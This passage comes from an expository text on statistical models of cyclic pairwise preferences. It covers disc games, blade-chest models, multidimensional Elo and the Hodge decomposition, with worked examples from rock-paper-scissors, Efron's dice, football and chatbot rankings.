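Single scores still have a clear meaning if one asks a narrower question: how well does a player do on average against a particular field of opponents? The match between scores and total wins under a balanced schedule holds even when there are cycles. Tang and colleagues extend it to average win rates when some players play more often than others, provided that opponents still meet at random. If opponent j makes up a share q(j) of the field, a player with score x has a predicted average win rate of

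sum over opponents j of q(j) × σ(x − s(j)).

This predicted average rises with x, and the best-fitting scores make it equal to each player's actual average. The sum includes players of the same kind, against whom the win rate is 50%. A player with a higher score therefore always has a higher average.

The uneven rock-paper-scissors schedule fits this description. Its pairings occur in the ratio 2 to 1 to 1, as they would if rock and scissors players were twice as common as paper players and everyone met at random. Rock is the best throw in that crowd, averaging 60%, compared with 50% for paper and 40% for scissors. The ranking is correct for this crowd, but it would be wrong to read it as a ranking of skill.

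Whether copies distort a rating also depends on the rating's purpose. If a tournament will contain ten players like C, someone choosing an entrant should give those games their full weight. Lanctot and colleagues make a related point about tests: if a method ignores duplicate tasks, evaluators can't make an important task count for more. But if someone just happened to upload the same program ten times, the average measures performance against a mix of opponents that nobody is interested in.

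This defence does not hold for every schedule. When opponents meet at random, plain win rates already give the same order as the scores. Scores are most useful when some players have faced harder opponents than others, because they can adjust for the difference. But that adjustment assumes additivity, which a cycle violates. If the pairings form a chain, like those in the proof by Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, the scores need not match any player's average against the whole field.

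## How a pairwise function represents a cycle

A table with a separate entry for each pair can represent any cycle, but it cannot predict the preference between two options that have never been compared. Most models of cycles therefore describe each option separately, as score-based models do, and calculate the log-odds from the two descriptions. Each description is an embedding, a list of several numbers, instead of a single score. Two numbers per option are enough to represent rock-paper-scissors.

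### The disc game

The disc game gives each option a point in a plane, with coordinates u and v, and sets

log-odds of a over b = u(a) × v(b) − v(a) × u(b).

Swapping a and b reverses the sign, as it should. Three points 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1 around the origin can represent rock, paper and scissors.

| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 0 |
| Scissors | −0.5 | 0.866 |
| Paper | −0.5 | −0.866 |

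For rock against scissors, the formula gives 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866, a win probability of 70%. Scissors against paper and paper against rock also give 0.866, so each throw beats the next 70% of the time.

The geometry is easier to see in terms of distances and angles. Strang, Sewell and colleagues (2022), in *Principal Trade-off Analysis*, write the same formula as

log-odds of a over b = r(a) × r(b) × sin(θ(b) − θ(a)),

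where r is a point's distance from the origin and θ its angle, measured counterclockwise. The angles determine who is the favourite: a beats every option that lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from it. The advantage is greatest at a quarter turn and vanishes for options in the same or exactly opposite directions. The distances determine how large the advantage is. If the squared radius of the circle triples, so do the log-odds, and each throw wins 93% of the time instead of 70%. A radius of 1.13 gives the 75% version of the game. An option at the origin is even with everything.

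The log-odds also equal twice the area of the triangle between the origin and the two points, with a sign for the direction. Rotating all the points around the origin therefore changes no forecast, and neither does stretching them in one direction while shrinking them by the same factor at right angles. Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, prove that such area-preserving changes are the only changes to the coordinates that leave every forecast the same. Adding a constant to every Bradley-Terry score likewise leaves that model's forecasts unchanged.

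Liu and colleagues also give a recipe for finding the points when the table is known. Pick two options p and q that are not evenly matched, and give each option i the coordinates

u(i) = log-odds of i over p,

v(i) = (log-odds of i over q) / (log-odds of p over q).

The recipe works for any table of three options with at least one uneven pair. In the cycle that was indistinguishable from a ranking under Elo, A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% and C beats A 60.1%. With A as p and B as q, the recipe puts A at (0, 1), B at (−1.10, 0) and C at (0.41, −1), and these points reproduce all three probabilities.

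With more options, one plane can no longer match every table, and this restriction lets it forecast results for pairs that have never met. Suppose a new throw has never met paper, but beats rock 75% of the time and loses to scissors 75% of the time. Those two results fix its two coordinates, which are the same as paper's, so the model forecasts an even match between the new throw and paper. For 130 chatbots, one plane has 257 independent numbers to estimate, compared with 129 for Bradley-Terry and 8,385 for the full table.

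### Why the origin matters

Bertrand and colleagues prove that a disc game is cyclic if its points surround the origin and transitive if they do not. They set aside the borderline case in which the origin lies exactly on the edge of the shape the points enclose.

If the points surround the origin, each step counterclockwise from one point to the next turns by less than 180 degrees, because a larger gap would leave one side of the origin empty. Each option therefore beats the next, and the last beats the first. If the points do not surround the origin, they all lie on one side of some line through it, so their directions span less than 180 degrees. The most clockwise option then beats all the others, the next one beats all but the first, and so on, which gives a ranking.

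"Cyclic" here means that one cycle runs through all the options, though some groups of three may still be transitive. Five points evenly spaced on a circle, for example, form ten groups of three, of which five are cycles and five are transitive. The cycle can also be weak. Rock, paper and scissors on a circle of radius 0.1 still surround the origin, but each would beat the next only 50.2% of the time.

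The same picture explains why an agent can cycle in self-play. When an agent at the point (u, v) trains against a copy of itself, its log-odds of winning rise fastest in the direction (v, −u), at right angles to the line from the origin. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) draws these best responses as arrows circling the origin. An agent that follows them in small steps always beats its previous version, but eventually returns to where it started.

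Sorting by angle also helps find the single ranking that agrees best with a table when each pair counts in proportion to its log-odds. This problem is hard for tables in general, but Liu and colleagues show that when the table fits in one plane, a computer only has to sort the options by angle and cut the circle at the right place. For A, B and C above, the cut falls between C and A, the most evenly matched pair, and the ranking is ABC.

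### Bradley-Terry as a line of points

If every option has v = 1, the disc game's formula becomes u(a) − u(b), which is the Bradley-Terry model with u as the score. The points then lie on a horizontal line above the origin. They cannot surround it however far they spread, so no cycle is possible. An agent adapting to its opponents also no longer goes in circles, because if it can only move along the line, it always gains by moving right, whichever opponent it faces.

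Points that lie above the horizontal axis but not on a single line give the model with a strength and a consistency for each player. Dividing u by v gives the strength, v is the consistency, and the disc game's formula turns into

log-odds of a over b = v(a) × v(b) × (u(a)/v(a) − u(b)/v(b)).

Bertrand and colleagues prove that every transitive disc game has coordinates of this kind, with all the v's positive. In the three-player game that Elo misranks, player 1 is at about (0.20, 0.10), player 2 at (2.94, 2.47) and player 3 at (0, 1). Player 1 beats both others because it is the most clockwise, but its wins are narrow because it is close to the origin.

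### An option that beats the whole cycle

A single plane cannot represent a fourth option, "dynamite", that beats rock, paper and scissors. Dynamite beats only the options less than half a turn counterclockwise from it, so rock, paper and scissors would all have to lie on the same side of a line through the origin. No such line exists, because the three form a cycle and therefore surround the origin. For the same reason, a single plane cannot represent an option that loses to all three.

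Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir (2021) prove in *A Theory of Tournament Representations* that, if there are no exact ties, one plane can represent which option wins each pair unless some option beats every member of a three-way cycle or loses to every member. They checked 114 tables of real preferences, with between 5 and 23 options, from sources such as elections and surveys about sushi and cars. One plane was enough for 76 of them. Fully transitive tables also pass this test, so those 76 did not necessarily contain cycles. The test covers only which option is preferred in each pair, and matching the percentages may take more dimensions.

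There are two simple ways to make room for dynamite. One is to add a score to the disc game:

log-odds of a over b = s(a) − s(b) + u(a) × v(b) − v(a) × u(b).

If dynamite has a score of 1.10 and sits at the origin, while the other three have scores of 0 and stay on the circle of radius 1.13, then dynamite beats each of them 75% of the time. Each of the three also beats the next one in the cycle 75% of the time.

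The other way is to add a second plane and sum the log-odds from the two. In the second plane, dynamite is at (1.10, 1) and the other three options are at (0, 1). All four points have height 1, so the second plane is equivalent to the score. If the points were free to lie anywhere in the second plane, each option would need two numbers instead of the one a score needs, but the plane could also represent a second cycle.

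The two planes contribute equally to this table, since all six pairings have log-odds of the same size and each plane accounts for three of them. A model with only one plane can therefore capture at most half of the sum of squared log-odds.

### Blades and chests

Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims reached a similar design from a different picture, a duel. In their blade-chest model of 2016, each player has a "blade" for attack and a "chest" to defend, and both are points in a space of d dimensions. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, describe its two versions, which differ in how they compare blades with chests. The distance version sets

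log-odds of a over b = |blade(b) − chest(a)|² − |blade(a) − chest(b)|² + s(a) − s(b),

so that, scores aside, a is the favourite if its blade is closer to b's chest than b's blade is to its own. The inner-product version sets

log-odds of a over b = blade(a) · chest(b) − blade(b) · chest(a) + s(a) − s(b),

where the dot stands for multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. If d is 1, the blade and the chest are single numbers, and the inner-product version is a disc game with an added score. In d dimensions it is the sum of d disc games and a score.

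The two versions are more alike than they look. Multiplying out the squares in the distance version gives

2 × (blade(a) · chest(b) − blade(b) · chest(a)) + t(a) − t(b), where t = |chest|² − |blade|²,

plus the difference of the scores s. The distance version is therefore the inner-product version at twice the size, with an extra score that depends on the lengths of the two vectors. If both versions also have free scores, they can represent exactly the same tables. Without free scores they differ. Using the unit-circle coordinates above as blades and chests, the inner-product version gives three 70% wins, while the distance version gives rock 56% against scissors, scissors 85% against paper and paper 96% against rock.

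With n dimensions, the model can represent any table of finite log-odds between n options. One way is to give the first option the blade (1, 0, 0, …), the second (0, 1, 0, …) and so on, so that each blade picks out one coordinate of the opponent's chest. Each option's chest then lists half the log-odds of every option against it, in the same order. This makes blade(a) · chest(b) half the log-odds of a over b, and blade(b) · chest(a) half the log-odds of b over a, which is the same number with the opposite sign. Subtracting the second from the first gives the full log-odds of a over b.

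Consider a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stronger move wins 75% of the time. With coordinates ordered rock, paper, scissors, rock has blade (1, 0, 0) and chest (0, 0.55, −0.55), and paper has blade (0, 1, 0) and chest (−0.55, 0, 0.55). Paper's log-odds against rock are 0.55 − (−0.55) = 1.10, which corresponds to a 75% chance of winning.

This guarantee is of limited use because a model with n dimensions has more numbers than the table it describes and, like the table, cannot predict the result for a pair that has not played. The model is informative only if a few dimensions are enough to approximate the real probabilities.

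### Sums of planes

A table's rank is the number of dimensions needed to represent it. This equals the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any row that is a weighted sum of the other remaining rows. The rank of a skew-symmetric table is always even.

This follows from the determinant, a number that is zero exactly when some row is redundant. Flipping a table over its diagonal never changes its determinant. But flipping a skew-symmetric table reverses the sign of every entry, which also reverses the sign of the determinant if the number of rows is odd. The determinant of such a table therefore equals its own negative, so it is zero and some row is redundant. Any skew-symmetric table of rank r contains a skew-symmetric table with r rows, none of them redundant, so r cannot be odd.

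Strang and colleagues explain that any skew-symmetric table is a sum of disc games, and that the number of games is half the table's rank. A table of three options has rank at most 2, so one plane is always enough, and 65 planes are always enough for 130 chatbots. Rajkumar and colleagues prove that representing every pattern of wins and losses among n options takes at least √n dimensions, which means at least six planes for 130 chatbots. A Bradley-Terry table with unequal scores also has rank 2, so low rank does not determine whether a table is cyclic or transitive.

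A standard calculation, the real Schur decomposition, finds the planes and orders them from strongest to weakest. The squares of their strengths add up to the sum of squared log-odds over all pairs. Strang and colleagues point out that keeping only the few strongest planes gives the approximation with the smallest squared error for that rank. Principal component analysis, which summarises many measurements by a few main directions of variation, has the same property.

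The planes themselves can also be informative. Strang and colleagues applied the method to several games, using a measure of advantage between competitors. In simplified poker, it separated the trade-off between bluffing and calling. In Pokémon, it grouped the creatures into clusters that matched their official types, from the contest results alone.

Bertrand and colleagues prove for the log-odds that at most one of these planes can be transitive. In a transitive plane, some weighted sum of the two coordinates is positive for every option. The decomposition makes the coordinates in different planes perpendicular, so multiplying a list from one plane by a list from another, option by option, gives products that add up to zero. Two transitive planes would each supply a list of positive numbers, and the products of those lists could not add up to zero. Apart from borderline cases, at least all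 but one of the planes are therefore cyclic.

Several models use this structure under different names. Multidimensional Elo adds planes to ordinary ratings, and the General Preference Model applies a sum of planes to language model answers, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) shows. Duan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity*, give each option one vector x and use

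log-odds of a over b = x(a)ᵀ Σ x(b) + x(a)ᵀ Γ x(a) − x(b)ᵀ Γ x(b).

Here Σ is a skew-symmetric matrix, and Γ is a matrix that turns each vector into a score. All options share both matrices, which are learned from the data. To keep Σ skew-symmetric, training adjusts an unrestricted matrix, and Σ is computed as that matrix minus its transpose.

Blade-chest with scores can represent every table that Duan and colleagues' model can, with the same number of dimensions for blades and chests together, because any skew-symmetric Σ is a sum of planes and a free score can match whatever Γ produces. Duan and colleagues present their model as more expressive than blade-chest, which is true if blade-chest has no scores. With scores included, the two models differ in how they learn.

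### Other ways to get a cycle

In 2005, David Causeur and François Husson proposed a two-dimensional extension of Bradley-Terry that uses distances rather than areas or planes to represent cycles. As Makhijani and Ugander describe it, each option is a point, and the distance between two points gives the size of the log-odds. Three points at equal distances can then represent rock-paper-scissors. The favourite in each pair is the option that has won most of their past games, so the model cannot determine a favourite for two options that have never met.

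Makhijani and Ugander themselves propose a majority-vote model. Each option has an odd number of skills, usually three, and a contest compares the two options on each skill separately, with some randomness. The option that comes out ahead on most skills wins. Every single skill gives a transitive ranking, but the majority can still be cyclic:

| | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | −1 |
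| B | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | −1 | 1 |

A leads B by 2 on the first two skills and trails by 4 on the third. If each skill follows the Bradley-Terry formula, A wins each of the first two comparisons 88% of the time and the third 2% of the time, so it wins at least two of the three 78% of the time. B beats C and C beats A at the same rate. This majority rule differs from the weighted sum of skills that reduces to ordinary Elo, because winning a skill by a large lead counts no more than winning it by a small one.

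Makhijani and Ugander prove that three skills can produce cycles of any length in which every win is nearly certain. Three skills can also approximate any table of three options as closely as desired, but not every table of five or more options.

Even a single scale can produce a cycle if the options vary in different ways. Makhijani and Ugander give the example of Efron's dice, four dice with these faces:

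| Die | Faces |
|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 |

Four dice can be numbered so that, when two are rolled and the higher number wins, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each two times in three. Bradley-Terry and the simplest version of Thurstone's model rule out such cycles by assuming that every option's performance varies in the same way around its typical value. With independent rolls, the lowest win probability in a three-way cycle cannot exceed about 62%, and in a cycle of any length it cannot exceed 75%. These limits do not apply to disc games or the majority-vote model.

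### Why fitting is harder than for scores

Researchers usually fit any of these models by maximum likelihood, with the same kind of step-by-step search as for Bradley-Terry. For Bradley-Terry, the search can't get stuck on a lower peak because the log-likelihood is concave. This means that halfway between any two points, the function is at least as high as the average of its values at those points.

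Disc games do not have this property. Turning the three points of rock-paper-scissors by 180 degrees around the origin leaves every forecast the same, so both positions fit the data equally well. Halfway between the two positions, all three points are at the origin and every forecast is 50%. If each pairing has played one game and the usual winner won it, the log-likelihood is −1.05 in both positions and −2.08 halfway between them.

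Makhijani and Ugander prove that a model cannot produce a cycle if it calculates each probability from the parameters of the two options and the logarithm of that probability is a concave function of those parameters. A simplified version of the proof starts with a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability above ½. The parameters of the first-named options (A, B and C) and those of the second-named options (B, C and A) have the same average, m, because they belong to the same three options. Concavity would require the log-probability of m beating m to be at least the average of the three original log-probabilities, and therefore above the logarithm of ½. But an option has exactly a 50% chance against an identical copy of itself, so the cycle is impossible. The same argument excludes longer cycles.

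The theorem implies only that a search may settle on a poor solution. Makhijani and Ugander repeated their fits five times on datasets with 10 to 100 options. The solutions differed, but for each model they fitted the data almost equally well. This is reassuring for datasets of this size but doesn't guarantee the same result for larger ones.

### Convex fitting with one number per pair

Lee and Chen nevertheless fit cyclic preferences by convex optimisation, which cannot get stuck at a lower peak. This does not contradict the theorem, because they apply concavity to different numbers. Makhijani and Ugander's result concerns parameters that belong to options, such as the coordinates of a point. Lee and Chen instead treat the log-odds of each pair as a separate unknown. If a has beaten b in y of N games, the pair contributes

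y × ln σ(m) + (N − y) × ln(1 − σ(m))

to the log-likelihood, where m is that pair's log-odds. This is a concave function of m, and so is the sum over all pairs. The proof's averaging step has nothing to work on here, because no option has parameters of its own that could be averaged with another's.

On its own, a full table would only return the observed win rates and give no information about pairs that have not played. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) lists Lee and Chen's approach among recent attempts to find a model between a full table and Bradley-Terry. In Lee and Chen's StarCraft II data, 1,958 players form about 1.9 million pairs, and only 1.9% of those pairs had played each other.

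Lee and Chen link the forecasts for different pairs by limiting the table's nuclear norm. For a table of log-odds, this is twice the sum of the strengths of its planes. The new throw beats rock 75% of the time and loses to scissors 75% of the time, but has never been played against paper. If it would beat paper half the time, the table fits in one plane and its nuclear norm is 4.9. If it would beat paper 75% of the time, the table needs a second plane and the norm rises to 6.2. Limiting the norm therefore favours an even match, which is also the disc game's forecast.

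The tables that satisfy a limit on the nuclear norm form a convex set, because the nuclear norm of an average of two tables never exceeds the larger of their two norms. Any peak the search finds within this set is therefore the highest one. A direct limit on the number of planes would not keep the problem convex, because the average of two one-plane tables may require two planes.

The fitting procedure alternates between two steps. It first adjusts the log-odds to fit the results better. If the nuclear norm then exceeds the limit, it subtracts the same amount from the strength of every plane and removes any plane whose strength would fall below zero. With strengths of 5, 2 and 0.5, for example, the norm is 15. To meet a limit of 9, the procedure subtracts 1.25 from each, which reduces the first two strengths to 3.75 and 0.75 and removes the third plane. Lee and Chen choose the limit by trying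 20 values and keeping the one that gives the best predictions for games not used in the fitting.

This approach allows a table to contain many weak planes as well as a few strong ones, as might happen if a few major trade-offs and many minor ones affected the results. But the limit weakens the strong planes along with the weak ones, which tends to pull forecasts towards 50%.

### The price of flexibility

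A model that can represent real cycles can also reproduce accidental ones. If three options are each compared once with the others and the results happen to form a cycle, a disc game fits them perfectly. Maximum likelihood estimation would keep moving the points away from the origin, pushing the forecasts towards certainty based on only three comparisons. Developers therefore need to limit the size of the embeddings or the number of planes, and test the result on new data.

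Restricting the model can also remove noise. Liu and colleagues simulated tables that truly fit in one plane, then ranked the options from a limited number of comparisons, using either the observed log-odds or the log-odds reduced to their strongest plane. The reduced version gave the better ranking in 68.6% of cases with 4 comparisons per pair and in 85.7% with 64.

Real tables may need more than one plane, but one sometimes captures most of the table. Liu and colleagues also examined 3,600 small tables in which a language model had judged the answers of seven AI systems to five questions. On average, the strongest plane captured 89.2% of the sum of squared log-odds. This share is high partly because a table of seven options has at most three planes. It is also little evidence of cycles, since a perfect Bradley-Terry table, which has no cycles, would score 100%.

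Lee and Chen prove that the average squared error of their estimated probabilities is at most proportional to the limit on the nuclear norm per option, divided by the square root of the number of opponents a typical option has faced. Halving this bound therefore takes four times as many opponents. No other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor for every table within the limit.

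The weak and moderate forms of transitivity offer no such guarantee, but strong transitivity offers a better one. With one comparison per pair, a hundredfold increase in the number of options reduces the guaranteed error by a factor of about 10 here and about 100 under strong transitivity.

The proof assumes that all pairs of players have a broadly similar chance of playing each other, which is false when organisers match players by rating. Lee and Chen note that a version of the result holds without this assumption, but with a different rate.

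In Lee and Chen's simulations, the method had a lower error than Bradley-Terry in every setting, with up to 2,000 options and ten planes. But the simulations favoured the method, because the tables consisted of random planes with almost no overall ranking for Bradley-Terry to estimate. On professional tennis, Bradley-Terry did slightly better, predicting 65.8% of results correctly, compared with 65.2% for the method. Lee and Chen suggest that tennis has little intransitivity, so Bradley-Terry, the smaller model, uses the data more efficiently.

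## Splitting preferences into a ranking and a cyclic remainder

A model with enough planes can reproduce any table of log-odds, but the planes alone do not show how much of the table a ranking could explain. The Hodge decomposition shows this by splitting the table into a transitive part, which consists of differences between scores, and a cyclic part, which is the remainder that no scores can explain. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) borrowed the method from geometry in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*. They argued that a ranking should come with a "certificate of reliability", and they used the size of the remainder as that certificate.

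### Averaging the rows

Suppose A beats B with log-odds of 2 (an 88% win rate), B beats C with log-odds of 1 (73%), and C beats A with log-odds of 0.6 (65%). Each option's score is the average of its log-odds against all three options, counting zero against itself.

| | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | −0.6 | 0.467 |
| B | −2 | 0 | 1 | −0.333 |
| C | 0.6 | −1 | 0 | −0.133 |

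Subtracting the score differences from the log-odds leaves the cyclic part.

| | Log-odds | Score difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| B over C | 1 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| C over A | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 |

The scores rank C above B, although B beats C 73% of the time, because B's heavy loss to A lowers B's average and C's win over A raises C's.

The squared log-odds add up to 4 + 1 + 0.36 = 5.36. The squared score differences account for 1.04 of this and the squared remainders for 4.32, so the cyclic part is 81% of the total. The two parts add up exactly to the total because every row of the remainder sums to zero. If you multiply each remainder by the matching score difference and add the products, each score is multiplied by a row sum of zero, so the result is zero. For the same reason, no other set of scores would leave a smaller sum of squared remainders.

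Balduzzi and colleagues describe Elo as essentially an average of log-odds, which is exact only when the log-odds are additive. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to equal numbers of games between A, B and C would be 0.32, −0.20 and −0.12, the same order with smaller gaps, because the fit matches each option's sum of win probabilities rather than its sum of log-odds. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, point out that even a balanced schedule therefore does not guarantee that a Bradley-Terry fit to wins and losses recovers the transitive part.

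### Sums around triangles

The remainder is zero everywhere exactly when, for every three options,

log-odds of A over B + log-odds of B over C + log-odds of C over A = 0.

This is the additivity condition with all the terms on one side. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that some set of Elo ratings reproduces a table of probabilities if and only if the table meets this condition. In the example the sum is 3.6, and the remainder for each pairing is a third of that. In a table of n options, the remainder for a pair is the total of the sums for all the triangles that contain it, divided by n.

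Jiang and colleagues compare the condition to a currency market. If trading through any three currencies and back to the first, such as from pounds to euros to dollars to pounds, never yields a profit, then each currency has a single price, and these prices determine all the exchange rates. The log exchange rates correspond to the log-odds, and the log prices correspond to the scores.

The test only needs to check the triangles that include one chosen chatbot. With 130 chatbots, that is 8,256 of the 357,760 triangles. The sum around any other triangle equals the combined sums around the three triangles that join its sides to the chosen chatbot, because the extra sides cancel.

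### Remainders without cycles

The cyclic part can be large even when there is no cycle. In the transitive game that Elo misranks, player 1 beats both others 55% of the time and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. The log-odds around the triangle sum to 0.20 + 2.94 − 0.20 = 2.94, and the cyclic part accounts for 33% of the sum of squared log-odds.

The result is similar for a strict ladder, in which the stronger player in any pair wins 75% of the time. The cyclic share is (n − 2)/(3n) for n players, which is 11% for three players and 33% for 130. In the ranking part, the best player beats the worst far more often than it beats the second best. The actual rate is 75% in both cases, and the remainder contains the difference.

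With three options, a cycle is impossible if the share is below one third and certain if it is above two thirds. Between those values, whether there is a cycle depends on the individual log-odds. In larger tables, a low share doesn't rule out a cycle, since a cycle among three of 130 options may contribute almost nothing to the total. A high enough share still guarantees one, but the level needed approaches 100% as the number of options grows.

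Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, trace the change from one kind of table to the other by starting with three options whose scores are evenly spaced and gradually adding a cycle. Strong transitivity fails once the cyclic share passes 11%, but the first option keeps beating the third until the share reaches 67%. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026), they describe preferences with a detectable cyclic part as "likely to be intransitive, but not necessarily so". "Likely" may be too strong if the size of the remainder is unknown, because with enough games a good test would also detect the remainder in the ladder.

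### Multidimensional Elo

Balduzzi and colleagues turn the decomposition into a forecasting model. Multidimensional Elo keeps a rating r for each player and adds k planes to describe the cyclic part:

log-odds of a over b = r(a) − r(b) + sum over the k planes of (u(a) × v(b) − v(a) × u(b)).

The ratings are the row averages, and the planes are the k strongest in the remainder. Within each plane, the players' coordinates add up to zero, so the planes cannot represent score differences. Each player has 2k + 1 numbers, and with k = 0 the model is ordinary Elo. A small k lets the model forecast games between players who have never met, as in the disc game. Balduzzi and colleagues also give a version that updates these numbers after each game.

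One plane is enough for A, B and C. If their three points are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1.18, the plane adds 1.2 to the log-odds at each step of the cycle, and the model reproduces all three win rates. One plane also corrected Elo's predictions of which player was favoured in games between the Go program Zen and two versions of AlphaGo.

### A split with no ratings fixed in advance

Bertrand and colleagues object to fixing the transitive part as a set of ratings before looking for planes. They apply the normal decomposition, also called the real Schur decomposition, directly to the table of log-odds. At most one of the resulting planes can be transitive, and they classify the whole game by its strongest plane.

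The two methods can disagree even about three players, for whom there is only one plane.

| | Cyclic share (Hodge) | Strongest plane |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive game that Elo misranks | 33% | Transitive |
| A, B and C above | 81% | Cyclic |

The methods disagree because they count different preferences as transitive. The Hodge decomposition counts only score differences, as if every player were equally consistent. A transitive plane also lets consistency vary, so it can represent player 1's narrow wins without a cyclic part. The transitive plane needs two numbers per player, while multidimensional Elo with one plane needs three.

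The strongest plane can also be misleading. In the earlier game, dynamite beats rock, paper and scissors, which form a 75% cycle among themselves. If dynamite wins 80% of the time, the strongest plane is the transitive one that separates dynamite from the rest, so the game counts as transitive. If it wins 70% of the time, the strongest plane is the cyclic one, so the game counts as cyclic, even though the cycle among the other three is unchanged. The Hodge share changes more gradually, from 39% to 63%, but does not identify which options form the cycle either.

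### Explaining the remainder with a few cycles

Singh and Davidov look for the individual cycles that make up the cyclic part. An elementary cycle adds the same amount to the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A, and leaves every other pair unchanged. Any cyclic part is a sum of elementary cycles, usually in many ways. With 20 options there are 1,140 possible elementary cycles, and 171 would be enough to build any cyclic part. They therefore search for the smallest set of elementary cycles that explains the data.

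A nonzero triangle sum is not enough to locate a block. If the only block joins options 1, 2 and 3, the triangle of 1, 2 and 4 also fails the test, because it shares a side with the block. Their method, forward tick-based selection, starts from pairs instead:

1. Fit the scores alone, and stop if chance could explain the misfit.
2. Test the remainder of each pair, correcting for the number of tests, and put a tick against the pairs where it is clearly not zero.
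3. Add the triangles in which all three pairs have ticks, then test the fit again.
4. If the fit is still poor, add triangles with two ticks, and then those with one.

A further step removes triangles that turn out to contribute little.

Singh and Davidov developed this method for numerical results, such as winning margins, and left a full treatment of wins and losses to later work. In a simulation with 20 options, 30 comparisons per pair and two true cycles, the method had an average squared error of 0.72, compared with 0.69 if the right cycles were known in advance. Using scores alone gave an error of 6.63, and estimating every pair separately gave 6.35. The simulation suits the method because the true remainder consisted of a few cycles. With fewer comparisons, the method often failed to find the right cycles.

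They also applied it to the 2022–23 season of the English Premier League, measuring each match by the difference in expected goals, an estimate based on the quality of each team's chances. A test rejected the scores-only model. The method then selected three blocks, each worth a little over one expected goal per match:

- Aston Villa over Brighton, Brighton over West Ham, and West Ham over Aston Villa
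- Chelsea over Liverpool, Liverpool over Manchester United, and Manchester United over Chelsea
- Leeds over Leicester, Leicester over Manchester City, and Manchester City over Leeds

Only the first two are cycles in the fitted results. In the third, Manchester City's score is so far above Leicester's that City remains the favourite by about 0.4 expected goals even after the adjustment. The evidence for all three is weak, because each pair of teams met only twice. No triangle had more than one tick, and the method selected these three from 54 candidates. The lasso, a standard technique for selecting a few variables from many, found no cycles in the same data.

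### How many games the measurement needs

When there are many players, random error falls mostly in the cyclic part. If all the players are evenly matched and every pair has played the same number of games, the observed log-odds are pure noise. This noise spreads evenly over all the independent ways the table can vary, most of which are cyclic. The expected cyclic share is (n − 2)/n, or about 33% for three players, 90% for 20 and 98% for 130. A large observed share is therefore weak evidence of real cycles unless the noise is small compared with the log-odds.

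Hamilton and colleagues studied how quickly such a measurement settles down. Their index is

(1 + size of the cyclic part) / (1 + size of the transitive part),

where the size is the square root of the sum of squares over the whole table. They call a game effectively intransitive if the index is above 1. It is 1.61 for A, B and C and 0.77 for the game that Elo misranks. Adding 1 to both sizes avoids division by zero, but it also pulls the index towards 1 when all the games are close.

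Hamilton and colleagues simulated three players who choose among rock, paper and scissors with different probabilities. The index gave a clear indication early on, but needed more than 1,000 games per pair to settle close to its true value, and longer in the more cyclic games. They doubt that any method can avoid needing a lot of data. Elo can work with few games because it assumes additivity, which a measure of intransitivity cannot do.

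Choosing games carefully can reduce the number needed. Yan, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Identify Top Elo Ratings*, keep a list of players who could still be the best, given the uncertainty in their ratings, and repeatedly schedule the pair on that list whose comparison is most uncertain. They offer a version for multidimensional Elo, but it uses the uncertainty measure for ordinary ratings, which falls when two players have faced the same opponents. Such games reveal little about a cyclic effect specific to that pair. The method also aims to find the top players, so it leaves much of the table poorly measured.

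Okahara and colleagues instead use a statistical prior that shrinks weakly supported cyclic effects towards zero and leaves strongly supported ones almost unchanged. They applied it to 10,693 fights among ten canaries, an average of 238 per pair, and estimated a cyclic share of 43%. Every table their method sampled as plausible given the data was intransitive.

The birds' sex and pairings accounted for about a third of this cyclic remainder. Males usually dominated females, but females tended to dominate their own mates in the breeding season. In one cycle, a female beat her mate, the mate beat a second male, and the second male beat the female. Okahara and colleagues warn that some of the unexplained part may reflect changes over time, since the data combine fights from June 1936 to March 1937.

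### Missing pairs, certain wins and the choice of scale

Row averages require a result for every pair. When some are missing, Jiang and colleagues choose the scores that leave the smallest squared remainder on the observed pairs, giving more weight to pairs with more comparisons. The cyclic share then describes only those pairs. If A and C had never met in the example, scores of 3, 1 and 0 would fit the other two results perfectly, so the measured cyclic share would be zero. Treating the missing match as even would give 60%. The true figure is 81%, but the observed results alone can't show which of the three figures is correct.

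Missing comparisons also weaken the triangle test. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, but A has never met C and B has never met D. The results contain no complete triangle, so the test cannot detect the cycle, yet no scores can explain the results. Jiang and colleagues call such a remainder harmonic and measure it separately from the part that shows up in triangles. If the harmonic part is small, they argue, a ranking may be reliable for options far apart in it even when it is unreliable for neighbours. For example, diners' collective preferences might be cyclic among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all diners prefer the second group to the first.

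Win rates of 0 or 1 cause a different problem, because their log-odds are infinite. Among the three Go programs, one version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70% of the time, the second beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Replacing the 100% with 99% gives a cyclic share of 52%, while 99.9% gives 46%. As the replacement approaches 100%, the share falls towards 33%, because a single pairing dominates the sum of squares. Bertrand and colleagues avoid replacing any win rates by fitting their planes to them with the logarithmic loss, which is defined at 0 and 1.

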